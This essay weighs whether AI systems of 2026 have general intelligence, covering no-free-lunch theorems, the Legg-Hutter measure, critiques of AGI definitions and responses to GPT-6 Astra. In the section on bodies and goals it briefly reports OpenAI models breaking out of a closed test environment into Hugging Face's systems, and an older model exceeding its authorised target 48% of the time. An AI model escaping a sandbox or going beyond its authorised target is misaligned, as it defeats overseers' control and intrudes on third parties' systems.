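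A related theorem covers search, such as looking for the highest point in a landscape. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint write that all search methods perform equally well on average over a set of equally likely problems only if the set includes every shuffled version of each problem. For a landscape, that means every way of rearranging the heights among the locations. Walking uphill works on real hills because neighbouring points have similar heights, but it doesn't help once the heights are shuffled. Igel and Toussaint conclude that the sets of problems people face in practice are unlikely to include all these shuffled versions.

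In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) agrees that the theorems don't describe the real world, and calls the uniform distribution a tool for proving results about other distributions. But he warns that knowing the world is not uniform doesn't tell anyone which learning method to use. Scientists normally test several methods on data they have held back and choose the one that does best. Wolpert points out that without some assumption about how the methods relate to the world's problems, there is no mathematical reason to prefer this to choosing the one that does worst.

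Experience can't supply the first such assumption either. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, illustrate this with imaginary creatures, each with a built-in answer to every possible question. On each of three days, the creatures face a different question, and those that answer wrongly die. If the original population contained every combination of answers in equal numbers, the survivors do no better than chance on day four. For evolution to produce creatures that generalise, some combinations must have been more common from the start. Ebtekar and colleagues think this was probably true of life on Earth, since molecules can form simple computing devices more easily than complicated ones.

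No system, therefore, can learn well in every possible world, as LeCun says. A general learner needs a bias that suits the world it is in. This makes generality relative, as the context view holds, but so far only to a world with patterns roughly like ours. Defenders of the system view can accept this with little change to their position, because every task anyone will give a machine comes from this world.

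The theorems also do not support the advice to build specialists, because they compare learners across all possible labellings, most of which are noise. Whether one machine can both predict how proteins fold and fold laundry depends on what the two tasks have in common and how much the machine can store, and engineers have to find that out by trying.

### What a Turing machine can learn

Hassabis based his claim about the brain on the Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that follows a fixed list of simple rules. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that a single such machine can run any program that any other can. Hassabis wrote that a general system's architecture is "capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)", and that brains and today's large AI models are approximately Turing machines. Elon Musk agreed with him.

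Running a program is different from learning one. Given unlimited memory and time, a home computer from the 1980s could run the best language model of 2026. Few people would call that computer generally intelligent, because someone else has to supply the program.

A lock with 40 switches shows how large the difference can be. Only one of its 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) settings opens it. A simple program can recognise the correct setting by comparing the 40 switches with a stored list. But a learner who is told only "open" or "shut" after each attempt needs about 550 billion attempts on average, which would take more than 17,000 years at one per second. Greater intelligence doesn't help, because each failed attempt rules out only one setting.

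Hassabis included data in his list of conditions, but with unlimited data, a program that only memorised every answer would also "learn" any task with a finite number of questions, so meeting those conditions is hardly a sign of intelligence.

His claim, taken literally, is false for tasks that continue without end. For any computer program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of zeros and ones, a second program can run the first and produce the opposite of each prediction. The second program's sequence is computable, but the first program gets every digit wrong, however much time, memory and data it has. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used an argument of this kind in 1963. An ideal method called Solomonoff induction avoids this problem by considering every possible program and giving more weight to shorter ones. Ebtekar and colleagues describe it as competitive with every computable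 learner, but no computer can carry it out exactly.

Goldfeder and colleagues object, more practically, that even if brains are approximately Turing machines, people have limited memory, time and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is correct, though most possible problems have no pattern and nobody could set them.

The appeal to Turing machines does distinguish people from pocket calculators. A person with a pencil and enough paper can follow any clearly explained procedure, even a new one, but a calculator cannot be taught any. Being able to run any program may therefore be necessary for a very general system, but it is far from sufficient. Hassabis seems to accept this. In January 2026, a month after comparing AI models to Turing machines, he said that existing systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, according to Fortune (2026).

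### Adding up every environment

In 2007 Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a way to measure universal intelligence. They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment here is anything that responds to an agent's actions and gives it rewards, such as a game or a maze. The measure covers every environment that a computer could simulate:

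Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

Here *π* is the agent and *μ* is an environment. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. The weight 2^(−*K*) halves with each additional bit, so simpler environments count for more, and the infinite sum stays finite.

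Suppose there are only two environments, a guessing game whose shortest program is 1 bit long and a maze whose shortest program is 3 bits long. Their weights are 1/2 and 1/8. Agent A is perfect at the game and useless in the maze, agent B is the reverse, and agent C earns 0.7 in both. (Real programs are much longer, but the arithmetic is the same.)

| Agent | Reward in the game | Reward in the maze | Score | Score with lengths swapped |
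|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4375 | 0.4375 |

A comes first and B last. But a program's length depends on the language it is written in, which is set by the reference machine, the universal Turing machine that runs it. On a different reference machine, the maze might take 1 bit and the game 3. B would then come first and A last, as the last column shows, even though the agents haven't changed.

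C, the only one with any breadth, doesn't score highest on either machine. It would have to earn more than 0.8 in both environments to beat the better specialist. The full measure includes infinitely many environments, so breadth can count for more, but still only in proportion to the environments' weights. An environment whose program is 20 bits longer than another's has about a millionth of the weight.

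No program can calculate *K* for every environment, so researchers can only approximate the measure. This is a practical problem, like the imprecision of thermometers. The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem because it affects the quantity they are trying to approximate.

### How much depends on the reference machine

The choice of universal machine can greatly change an environment's weight in the Legg-Hutter measure, though it hardly matters for many other purposes. Any universal machine can imitate another by running a translator first, so changing machines lengthens a program by at most the length of the translator. A thousand-bit translator is negligible for a program of a billion bits, but an extra thousand bits divides an environment's weight by 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Short programs have most of the weight, and a translator adds the most to them in proportion to their length.

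Jan Leike and Hutter himself proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that any computable way of behaving can score as close to the maximum as anyone likes, given the right reference machine. They also showed that AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent, can score close to the minimum if the measure uses a different reference machine from AIXI's own. They concluded that Legg-Hutter intelligence is entirely subjective.

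A foolish agent could outscore a brilliant one. Suppose an environment gives full reward to an agent that only ever answers "banana", and gives nothing from the first time it answers anything else. Someone could design a reference machine on which the program for this environment is the single digit 0, and every other program has to begin with twenty 1s. The banana environment then has a weight of 1/2, while all the others together weigh less than one-millionth. An agent that can only say "banana" scores at least 1/2, and a brilliant agent that opens with any other word scores less than one-millionth.

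Researchers could sensibly avoid such a contrived machine by choosing a plain one with no environment built in, but they would need a standard of plainness. If a plain machine is one with a short description, someone has to choose the language of the description, and that choice raises the same problem. Researchers might still find that the machines they consider reasonable give similar rankings, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

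Leike and Hutter proved that, across all computable environments, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. However foolish an agent is, some environment rewards exactly what it does. If one agent did have such an advantage, no choice of weights could reverse the two agents' order, and the comparison would come out the same on every machine. Such comparisons are possible only within a restricted set of environments, which again raises the question of who chooses the set.

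Ebtekar and colleagues, who again include Hutter, accept the dependence and try to make it meaningful. They replace absolute simplicity with an "information vantage point", meaning all the information a learner already has access to. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone who has memorised the play needs only the three words "Text of Hamlet" to retrieve it. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that a rival can predict better than the ideal learner at a given vantage point only to the extent that the rival's code already contains extra information about the data. This gives a principled reason for choosing one machine over another. But their theorem is about prediction, whereas the Legg-Hutter measure is about action. A measure based on a vantage point would also, by design, be relative to that vantage point.

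### Software and whatever interprets it

Michael Timothy Bennett, a researcher at the Australian National University, sees the choice of reference machine as one case of a wider mistake, that of treating intelligence as a property of software alone. In *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), he writes success as *f*₃(*f*₂(*f*₁)), where *f*₁ is the software, *f*₂ is the hardware that turns it into behaviour, and *f*₃ is the environment, including the people who decide whether the behaviour succeeded. A change in the hardware or environment can change the result even if the software stays the same.

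Suppose a program controls a robot and outputs a 1 at every junction. In one robot, a 1 makes the wheels turn left, and in another it makes them turn right. If the way out of a maze is always to the left, the program gets the first robot out but not the second. The code alone therefore doesn't determine how good the program is at mazes. Bennett calls the assumption that it does "computational dualism", after René Descartes, who thought that a gland in the brain connected the mind to the body. In Bennett's view, AI researchers have replaced the gland with a Turing machine.

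This is a sound objection to any score for software that leaves out the interpreter, but software can still make a difference of its own. Researchers can test for that difference by holding the hardware and the environment fixed and comparing programs. Similarly, a recipe has no taste until someone cooks it, and the result depends on the oven and the diner. But if one cook makes two recipes in the same oven for the same diner, any consistent difference in taste is due to the recipes.

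Bennett instead describes the software, body and environment together. One system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, and some that the other can't. This avoids weights but leaves most pairs of systems unranked. If a chess engine can't cook and a cook can't beat the engine at chess, neither is more adaptable than the other. Bennett defines an AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. If "at least as generally" follows the same rule, a machine that made discoveries in every science but failed at one small task that scientists can do would not qualify.

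Bennett also questions whether simplicity is the right guide to generality. He recommends choosing the hypothesis that fits the evidence while ruling out as little else as possible. In experiments with binary arithmetic, this rule improved the rate of successful generalisation by 110 to 500% over choosing the simplest hypothesis. Binary arithmetic is a very small domain, though, and the results don't show that the rule would work as well in others.

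### Nine axioms for AGI

*The Relativity of AGI* goes further than Bennett and states the dependence on tasks as a series of theorems. It defines AGI relative to a set of tasks, the probability of each task, a scoring rule and a budget of resources such as computing power, memory and time. Given these, a system is an AGI if it satisfies nine axioms.

| Axiom | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| Breadth | Reach a set score on most tasks |
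| Adaptivity | Reach a set score after limited practice |
| Transfer | Do better on new tasks because of earlier ones |
| Compositionality | Usually manage a combination of two tasks it can do separately, without an explosion in cost |
| Robustness | Usually lose little when a task changes slightly |
| Autonomy | Pursue high-level goals without reprogramming for each task |
| Tool use | Do better with tools than without them |
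| Calibration | Judge its own chances of success accurately |
| Constraint adherence | Rarely break the rules it works under |

Most of these axioms are reasonable requirements. Oddly, though, a system that already solved every task perfectly would fail the one on tool use, because no tool could improve its score.

The first theorem is that a system can count as an AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The proof compares a distribution containing only a task the system does well with one containing only a task it does badly. The theorem is true, but it follows almost directly from including the distribution in the definition of AGI. It doesn't rule out a definition that depends on the system alone.

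Another theorem proves that a system's lowest possible average score, over all ways of weighting a finite set of tasks, equals its score on its worst task. This is meant to show that no AGI can be independent of the distribution of tasks, but it doesn't rule that out. A system that scores 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9 on three tasks averages at least 0.8 under any weighting, so if the pass mark is 0.75, it passes under every distribution. The theorem therefore implies that independence from the distribution requires competence at every task in the set.

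*The Relativity of AGI* also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can stop a system from being an AGI. But its proof requires a change larger than the failure rate that the breadth axiom allows. Suppose the axiom allows failure on 10% of tasks and a system fails on 4%. The system would stop being an AGI only if more than 6 in every 100 tasks were changed from ones it could do to ones it couldn't. An arbitrarily small change is enough only for a system that is already at the limit.

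The theorem against universal robustness contains an error. According to the theorem, a system fails the robustness axiom if a slight change to the tasks ever lowers its performance by more than the permitted amount. But the axiom allows some drops this large. If it allows them on 5% of tasks and they occur on 1%, the system passes. The proof works only if the axiom allows none.

Another theorem limits the expected difference between a system's average score on the tasks it has practised and its average on all tasks of the same kind. This is a standard result, useful for judging how much to trust a test. It puts no ceiling on how well a system can perform on new tasks, so the abstract is wrong to describe it as "ruling out unbounded generalization".

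The most dramatic claim is that no computer program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is an AGI, and so no system can certify itself. The proof relies on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about what programs can determine about other programs. The theorem covers programs that may run for ever, whereas the axioms apply to systems with limited time and memory. For a finite set of tasks, an examiner could in principle run such a system on every task until its time ran out and record the scores, although this might take impractically long.

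Even if the claim were correct, it wouldn't make AGI relative or unreal. Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Yet any program run on a given input either stops or doesn't, and programmers often prove that particular programs will stop.

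## What is the case that AI systems already have general intelligence?

No system, human or machine, can learn well in every possible world, but most of us still call people intelligent. Defenders of the system view therefore argue that if people count as generally intelligent despite their limits, a machine with comparable abilities should too.

### Language as a way into other tasks

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig announced in 2023 that AGI had arrived. According to Musser, their evidence was that language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. In September 2026, Agüera y Arcas argued that this happens because predicting the next word well takes knowledge of the world as well as grammar. He therefore calls language an "AGI-complete" task. The phrase adapts a term from computer science, where a problem is "complete" for a group of problems if a method for solving it could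 be used to solve all the others.

A model that predicted text perfectly would need most of the skills that people write about. It would have to add to continue "The sum of 4,817 and 2,966 is" correctly, and know some medicine to continue a list of symptoms followed by "The diagnosis was". No real model is perfect, so this argument gives a reason to expect broader abilities from better prediction, but it doesn't show how broad current models' abilities are.

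In humans, language is a separate faculty. People who lose it through brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language models have no such clean separation between language and reasoning, and that they can use other programs for tasks they do poorly.

Accepting any request, one reason given for calling language models general, isn't enough by itself to make a system general. A Magic 8-Ball, the toy that answers yes-or-no questions with a random phrase, also accepts an unlimited range of questions. A language model is more general than the toy because many of its answers are good.

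Two veterans of AGI research remain unconvinced. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and learn better after reading far less. Goertzel, who has been using GPT-6 Astra, says it only does faster what he could do himself and lacks a creative spark. These complaints are about efficiency and level of ability, and a machine could have both faults and still do many kinds of things.

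### Judging machines as we judge people

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) give the fullest defence of the position in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February. They argue that general intelligence takes breadth, meaning abilities in several fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in each. They judge how much of each is enough from clear cases, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

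They then reject requirements that people often add. General intelligence doesn't require perfection, since experts make mistakes in their own fields, or universality, since nobody can do every cognitive task. In an article for the University of California San Diego, Erika Johnson reports their example of the octopus, which can control each of its eight arms independently. Nobody thinks humans are less intelligent because they can't do this.

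Chen and colleagues think no single test decides whether an AI system has general intelligence, but that evidence adds up, and they sort it into three tiers. A system in the lowest tier can hold an adequate conversation. One in the middle tier can win gold medals at olympiads and solve PhD-level problems in several fields. One in the top tier can make revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people ever do. They think the best models had already reached the middle tier. Johnson mentions an experiment from March 2025 in which judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they identified real people as human.

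We credit other people with general intelligence on far weaker evidence than an olympiad medal. In Johnson's article, Chen concludes that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

The case depends heavily on its starting definition, a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". "A human" could mean a single person or humanity as a whole. Suppose there are 100 kinds of cognitive task, each of which somebody can do, and a typical adult can do 40 of them. A model that can do 60 can do more than the typical adult, but not almost everything that humanity can do. Chen's remark about individual humans fits the single-person reading, which is easier to meet and makes the comparison with people seem fair.

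### Are the right answers enough?

The philosopher Tim Maudlin thinks behaviour alone can't establish intelligence. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, he imagines a table that lists a sensible reply to every message anyone could type. A machine that only looked up replies in this table would converse perfectly, but Maudlin says no one would call it intelligent.

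Nobody could build such a table, because 26 letters and a space allow about 10¹⁴³ possible messages of 100 characters, while the visible universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin accepts this but says the example matters conceptually, because if one unintelligent system could give all the right answers, another, much smaller one might do so too.

The table shows that a system can give good answers without being intelligent, but good answers could still be strong evidence of intelligence. A real machine can't store every reply, so one that keeps answering well must work out many of its replies. Maudlin cites language models as proof that an unintelligent system can be small, but whether they are unintelligent is the point in dispute.

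He has a better argument about evidence. It matters whether a person or a machine produced an answer, because we know a good deal about people. Someone who passes a bar exam can almost certainly also follow a film and plan a dinner. A machine may pass in a very different way, so its score is weaker evidence of its other abilities. That is a good reason to test machines on more tasks than we would set a person.

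The artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio makes a different objection in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (2026). He traces the Nature argument to functionalism, which he describes as the assumption that a machine is intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were. Engineers build language models to produce text that looks like the work of a thinking person. He argues that it is circular to then treat such text as evidence of thought. He would say only that a model behaves "as if it knows the law".

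The circularity is a serious problem for the Turing test, where the whole task is to sound human. It matters less when an answer can be checked without relying on a reader's impression. Salvaggio grants that code either runs or doesn't, so a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to tell from one that can. Other tasks depend on who is speaking. A model can write an account of a police beating, but it has no experience of one to report. Anyone who counts giving testimony or keeping a lonely person company among the tasks of a general intelligence has a reason to say that language models fall short.

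### Copying patterns and modelling the world

Critics who call language models "stochastic parrots" say the models recombine patterns from their training text without understanding and so must fail on truly new problems. The olympiad medals are evidence against this, because the problems are new each year. Several readers commenting on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) put the objection more carefully, saying that models can interpolate, or fill the gaps between examples they have seen, but can't extrapolate beyond them. One thought that a model could produce a Beatles song in the style of the composer Anton Webern, but not "Eleanor Rigby".

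The philosopher Cameron Buckner replied that the distinction is hard to apply to systems that handle many features at once. Suppose a program has recorded the heights of 100 people. The chance that the next person's height falls between the shortest and the tallest is about 98%. If the program has recorded 1,000 unrelated features of each person, the chance that the next person falls within the recorded range on all of them is about two in a billion. By this measure, almost every new case requires extrapolation.

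By November, AI had proved far harder theorems than it had in February, when its originality was still open to doubt. A paper quoted at Leiter Reports in February described AI solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but cautioned that the right expert could easily have solved any of them. Another reader saw no reason to expect language models to produce original proofs at all.

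A related objection is that language models have no model of the world. Chen and colleagues answer that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. In this sense, someone who can say what would happen if a dropped glass were made of rubber has a model of glasses and floors. Ali Hasan, a commenter at Daily Nous, objects that they ignore John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. Like Maudlin's table, the room is an objection to the claim that a system understands its answers, but not to the claim that it can answer many kinds of questions.

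Other critics point to the models' mistakes. One reader at Leiter Reports described how the statistician Gary Smith asked models to draw a possum with its body parts labelled. They drew the animal well but might label a foot "ear". Another reader, who works on computer vision, blamed the way developers had attached image programs to language models, and expected the developers to fix the problem within a few years.

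Astra provides better evidence of a world model. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) quotes the organisers of ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar games without instructions. They found that Astra wrote itself compact notes on how each game worked, including what each control did. Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of this kind, and he calls the result "extraordinarily vindicating". He adds that nobody knows how robust the ability is and expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

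### Bodies and goals

Language models don't have bodies, but Chen and colleagues think we would still call an alien intelligent if it communicated only by radio. They also mention the physicist Stephen Hawking, who worked almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Will Conner, a commenter at Daily Nous, answers that Hawking had a body and acted on his own initiative. Conner thinks a body matters because a general intelligence has to adapt to feedback from its surroundings. Coding agents get some feedback of this kind when they run a program, read the error message and try again.

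Daniel Story, another commenter there, says Chen and colleagues are inconsistent because they define general intelligence by what humans can do, but call it anthropocentric bias when a critic brings up human movement. His objection depends on whether guiding a hand counts as a cognitive task. If it does, a model without a body fails at some of the tasks in their definition.

They answer the objection about agency by arguing that intelligence doesn't require autonomy. They accept that language models don't form independent goals or act unprompted, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as answering accurately whenever people consult it. Conner finds this argument too hasty, because he thinks it plausible that a general intelligence must be able to form new goals in new situations and adapt as it pursues them.

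Some evidence from 2026 bears on whether AI systems already have general intelligence. A player of ARC-AGI-3 must work out each game's goal as well as how to reach it. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a later test based on that incident, an older model went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did.

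The models can evidently work out steps that nobody suggested to reach a goal. But someone had set their tasks, so this isn't evidence that they choose for themselves what to work on. A translator who only takes assignments from clients has the same limitation at work, though the translator makes many other choices in life.

### False statements, slow learning and cost

Language models sometimes state falsehoods with confidence. Chen and colleagues reply that humans also have false memories and biases, and often assert them confidently. Elisa Freschi, writing at Daily Nous, objects that a model's mistakes can be very different from a person's, because they come from a wrong statistical association. Another commenter adds that a philosophy professor can say roughly where their own answers might be wrong.

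Flagging doubtful answers can make a large practical difference. Suppose a professor gets 10 out of 100 answers wrong but flags 15 as doubtful, including 9 of the wrong ones. Someone who checks those 15 answers finds all but one of the errors. If a model also gets 10 wrong but gives no useful warning, the same person would have to check about 90 answers to do as well. The model is less reliable, which counts against its depth, but it can answer just as many kinds of questions.

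Chen and colleagues also deny that slow learning shows a lack of intelligence. They say that someone who took ten years to master chess plays as well as someone who reached the same level in one year. Freschi replies that the gap between a baby and a language model is too large for this comparison, and that babies must be learning in a different way.

The chess reply fails if intelligence is efficient learning, as Chollet holds. But Astra does fairly well by that definition too. According to the AGI Society, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3. It could do so only after training on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. A defender might compare that training to evolution, which also took a long time to produce brains that learn fast.

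One reader at Leiter Reports wanted to compare machines and humans that use the same amount of energy and space. He wrote that ignoring those limits is like firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing it with a bird and announcing that we have achieved flight. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best run cost $18,817, whereas the energy a person's brain uses in a 90-minute session of the games would cost about 0.6 cents as electricity. The expense doesn't mean that Astra lacks the ability, but it is a serious failing by Bach's standard.

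### Two declarations in September 2026

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the press briefing and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". The Next Web (2026) reports that Brockman left readers to decide for themselves and that OpenAI's official account didn't use the term.

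Three days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". Huang pointed out that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. The stock market barely reacted, according to the full headline of *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026).

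Huang had already said "We've achieved AGI" in March (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*). According to TechSpot, he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. If AGI existed in March, it can't have arrived in September unless Huang meant something different by the term, and nobody can tell whether he did without a definition.

Marcus answered that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that critics keep raising the standard. Marcus had helped write the ten-area definition of AGI, but now referred instead to ten tasks from a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. Several of those tasks look more like tests of superintelligence.

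The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities, and that he was confident there are trivial things an eight-year-old can do that it can't. He is probably right, but matching all human capabilities is the more demanding reading of "what a human can do". Chen and colleagues don't require universality, so they could accept every such failure without giving up their argument.

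### Astra and the proposed tests

Neither executive named a test, so the AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed. It notes that no test for AGI is generally accepted. The table shows part of the evidence available in September.

| Test | What the machine must do | Evidence on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation Game (Turing test) | Converse like a human | From earlier GPT models |
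| Lovelace Test | Create something its designers can't explain by its design | From earlier GPT models |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Work out unfamiliar games | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Carry out tasks on a computer | 72.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer expert questions in many subjects | 57.2% |
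| Marcus–Brundage tasks | Complete at least eight of ten varied tasks | No known success on any of the ten by any AI |

The last entry relies on Marcus's statement at the time of the launch, which the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes. Most of the tests have no pass mark for AGI, so their scores can't show whether Astra passed or failed. The Marcus–Brundage tasks do have one, but Marcus said only that he would like to see whether Astra could make progress on them.

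The AGI Society also lists tests that need a body, such as Wozniak's coffee test, and says that some proposed dimensions of general intelligence have not been directly evaluated on Astra. Missing results don't count as failures, but Astra's record consists largely of computer tasks, so it can't support a claim about everything humans do.

Within days of the declarations, OpenAI also announced that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for flowing fluids always have smooth solutions. An internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra put it into a form that a computer could check. The AGI Society therefore doesn't credit Astra with the discovery. If generality belongs to a particular system, nobody can establish it by combining the best results of several systems.

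A reader at Leiter Reports doubted that there is a single "it" to be intelligent, and asked why GPT-4 and GPT-5, or two conversations with the same model, should count as separate beings. Two models have different learned parameters, which is enough to identify which one found a proof, but it is harder to draw the boundary between a model and its tools.

### What the autumn's results add

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is more evidence against the parrot objection, and it seems to reach the top tier that Chen and colleagues described, at least in mathematics.

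Claude's proof is mainly evidence about the level of a system's ability. A mathematical discovery, however great, doesn't add to the number of fields in which a system is competent, and AlphaGo was superhuman at Go without being general. The proof is somewhat relevant to breadth, indirectly, because Claude also writes letters and computer programs. Systems trained for many uses can evidently reach the highest level in at least one of them.

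In another result from November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the organisation's "employee standard", including the two that lead its capabilities index. One organisation's work is a small sample, but the result illustrates how a system's breadth depends on the level of performance required.

### What remains a choice

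The case is strong if individual humans have general intelligence, behaviour is good evidence of it, and the relevant tasks are ones a person could do at a desk. The best models of late 2026 probably do more kinds of these tasks than any one person, and do many of them at an expert's level. It would be hard to write a standard that includes ordinary adults and excludes these models without mentioning bodies, long-term memory, independent goals, reliability or how a system arrives at its answers.

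*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply to the Nature comment, calls human-level intelligence a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so AI systems may have it in one sense and not in another. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, writing at Daily Nous, has no doubt that humans are more general than thermostats, but he thinks some AI systems are now so different from us that neither is more general than the other.

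Easwaran also points out that Chen and colleagues set aside the view that general intelligence doesn't exist even in humans. They call this view coherent but too remote from most discussion of AI. Their argument therefore doesn't answer the rejection view, since Vallor or Gopnik could accept the comparison between people and machines and conclude that neither has general intelligence.

Someone who holds the context view could accept nearly all of this case and say that the models are general relative to the desk work of educated adults. To establish the system view, a defender would also have to show that the models still count as general under other reasonable choices of tasks.

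## What does it mean to assess generality relative to a set of tasks?

On the context view, the claim "this model is general" is incomplete until someone specifies which tasks count, how much each one counts, how well the model must do them, and how much time, money and computing power it may use. Other versions of the view add the model's tools or the society around it, but tasks are the simplest place to start.

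Suppose two systems attempt ten office tasks, each scored from 0 to 1. System A gets 0.9 on eight of them and 0.1 on the other two. System B gets 0.7 on all ten.

| Comparison | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Tasks done at 0.6 or better | 8 | 10 |
| Tasks done at 0.8 or better | 8 | 0 |

A has the higher average score. B does more of the tasks if 0.6 is good enough, but A does more if the work has to reach 0.8. The weights also matter, since A's two weak tasks make up a fifth of the average, and B would overtake A if they made up more than a quarter. And if A needed an hour for each task and B only a minute, A could fail every task under a ten-minute limit. So the same two systems can rank differently in generality depending on the scoring rule, the weights and the time limit.

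*A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (2014) makes the dependence explicit by writing the average as

Ψ(*π*, *M*, *p*) = Σ *p*(*μ*) × E[*R*(*π*, *μ*)]

where *π* is the system, *M* the set of tasks, *p*(*μ*) the weight of each task *μ*, and E[*R*(*π*, *μ*)] the result to expect from the system on that task. Anyone who changes *M* or *p* can give the same system a different score. The Legg-Hutter measure has this form too, with every environment a computer could simulate in place of *M*. More practical proposals use a narrower set, and some of them measure something other than an average.

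### How efficiently a system learns

*Towards A Measure Of General Machine Intelligence* (2021) quotes Chollet's definition of intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The definition also takes account of what the system knew at the start, how much it practiced, and how different the test was from the practice. If one person passes a driving test after 10 lessons and another after 40, the first learned more efficiently, unless that person already had experience driving other vehicles, such as tractors.

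In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet calls the difference between practice and test "generalization difficulty". It depends on how much the shortest program that performs perfectly in training would have to change to do well enough on the test. Suppose the training problems involve adding two-digit numbers and the test problems involve adding three-digit numbers. If the shortest program for the training problems can already add numbers of any length, the difficulty is 0, even though every number in the test is new. If the test is subtraction instead, and 40% of the program it needs is new, the difficulty is 0.4.

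As with the Legg-Hutter measure, nobody can calculate this exactly. Chollet's ARC puzzles are a practical substitute. *Towards A Measure Of General Machine Intelligence* proposes another, a score called the g-index, and calculates it for several well-known models.

Chollet's definition makes generality relative to a scope of tasks and to a system's prior knowledge. Researchers who agree on the scope could still disagree about how much prior knowledge a model had, especially if its developer kept the training data secret.

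### Counting kinds of task

The Levels of AGI scheme includes "metacognitive" tasks, such as planning and judging one's own work, and compares a system with skilled adults. One reason to compare AI with skilled adults, Todd writes in *Do we already have AGI?*, is that employers hire specialists for most jobs, not people at random. Todd adds that the scheme's 2025 update still put AI at the "Emerging" level.

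The scheme compares a machine with the workers in each occupation separately. If the standard for translation is the median translator and the standard for contracts is the median contract lawyer, hardly any human reaches the "Competent" level across a wide range of tasks.

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel measure generality by counting the domains a system can work in instead of grading its performance. They rated four systems on a scale that starts at G.0, for a system that can't do anything, and has five steps above it.

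| Degree | What the system masters | Systems at this degree |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | One task | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A set of closely related tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Several domains that call for different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | Most domains of human cognitive work | None of the four |
| G.5 | All of them | None of the four |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assign ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same degree of generality, although Claude was the stronger model and could operate a computer. They record that difference on separate scales, for the complexity of a system's goals and for its effect on its surroundings. Their generality scale measures only breadth, so it doesn't reflect a model's progress within the domains it already covers.

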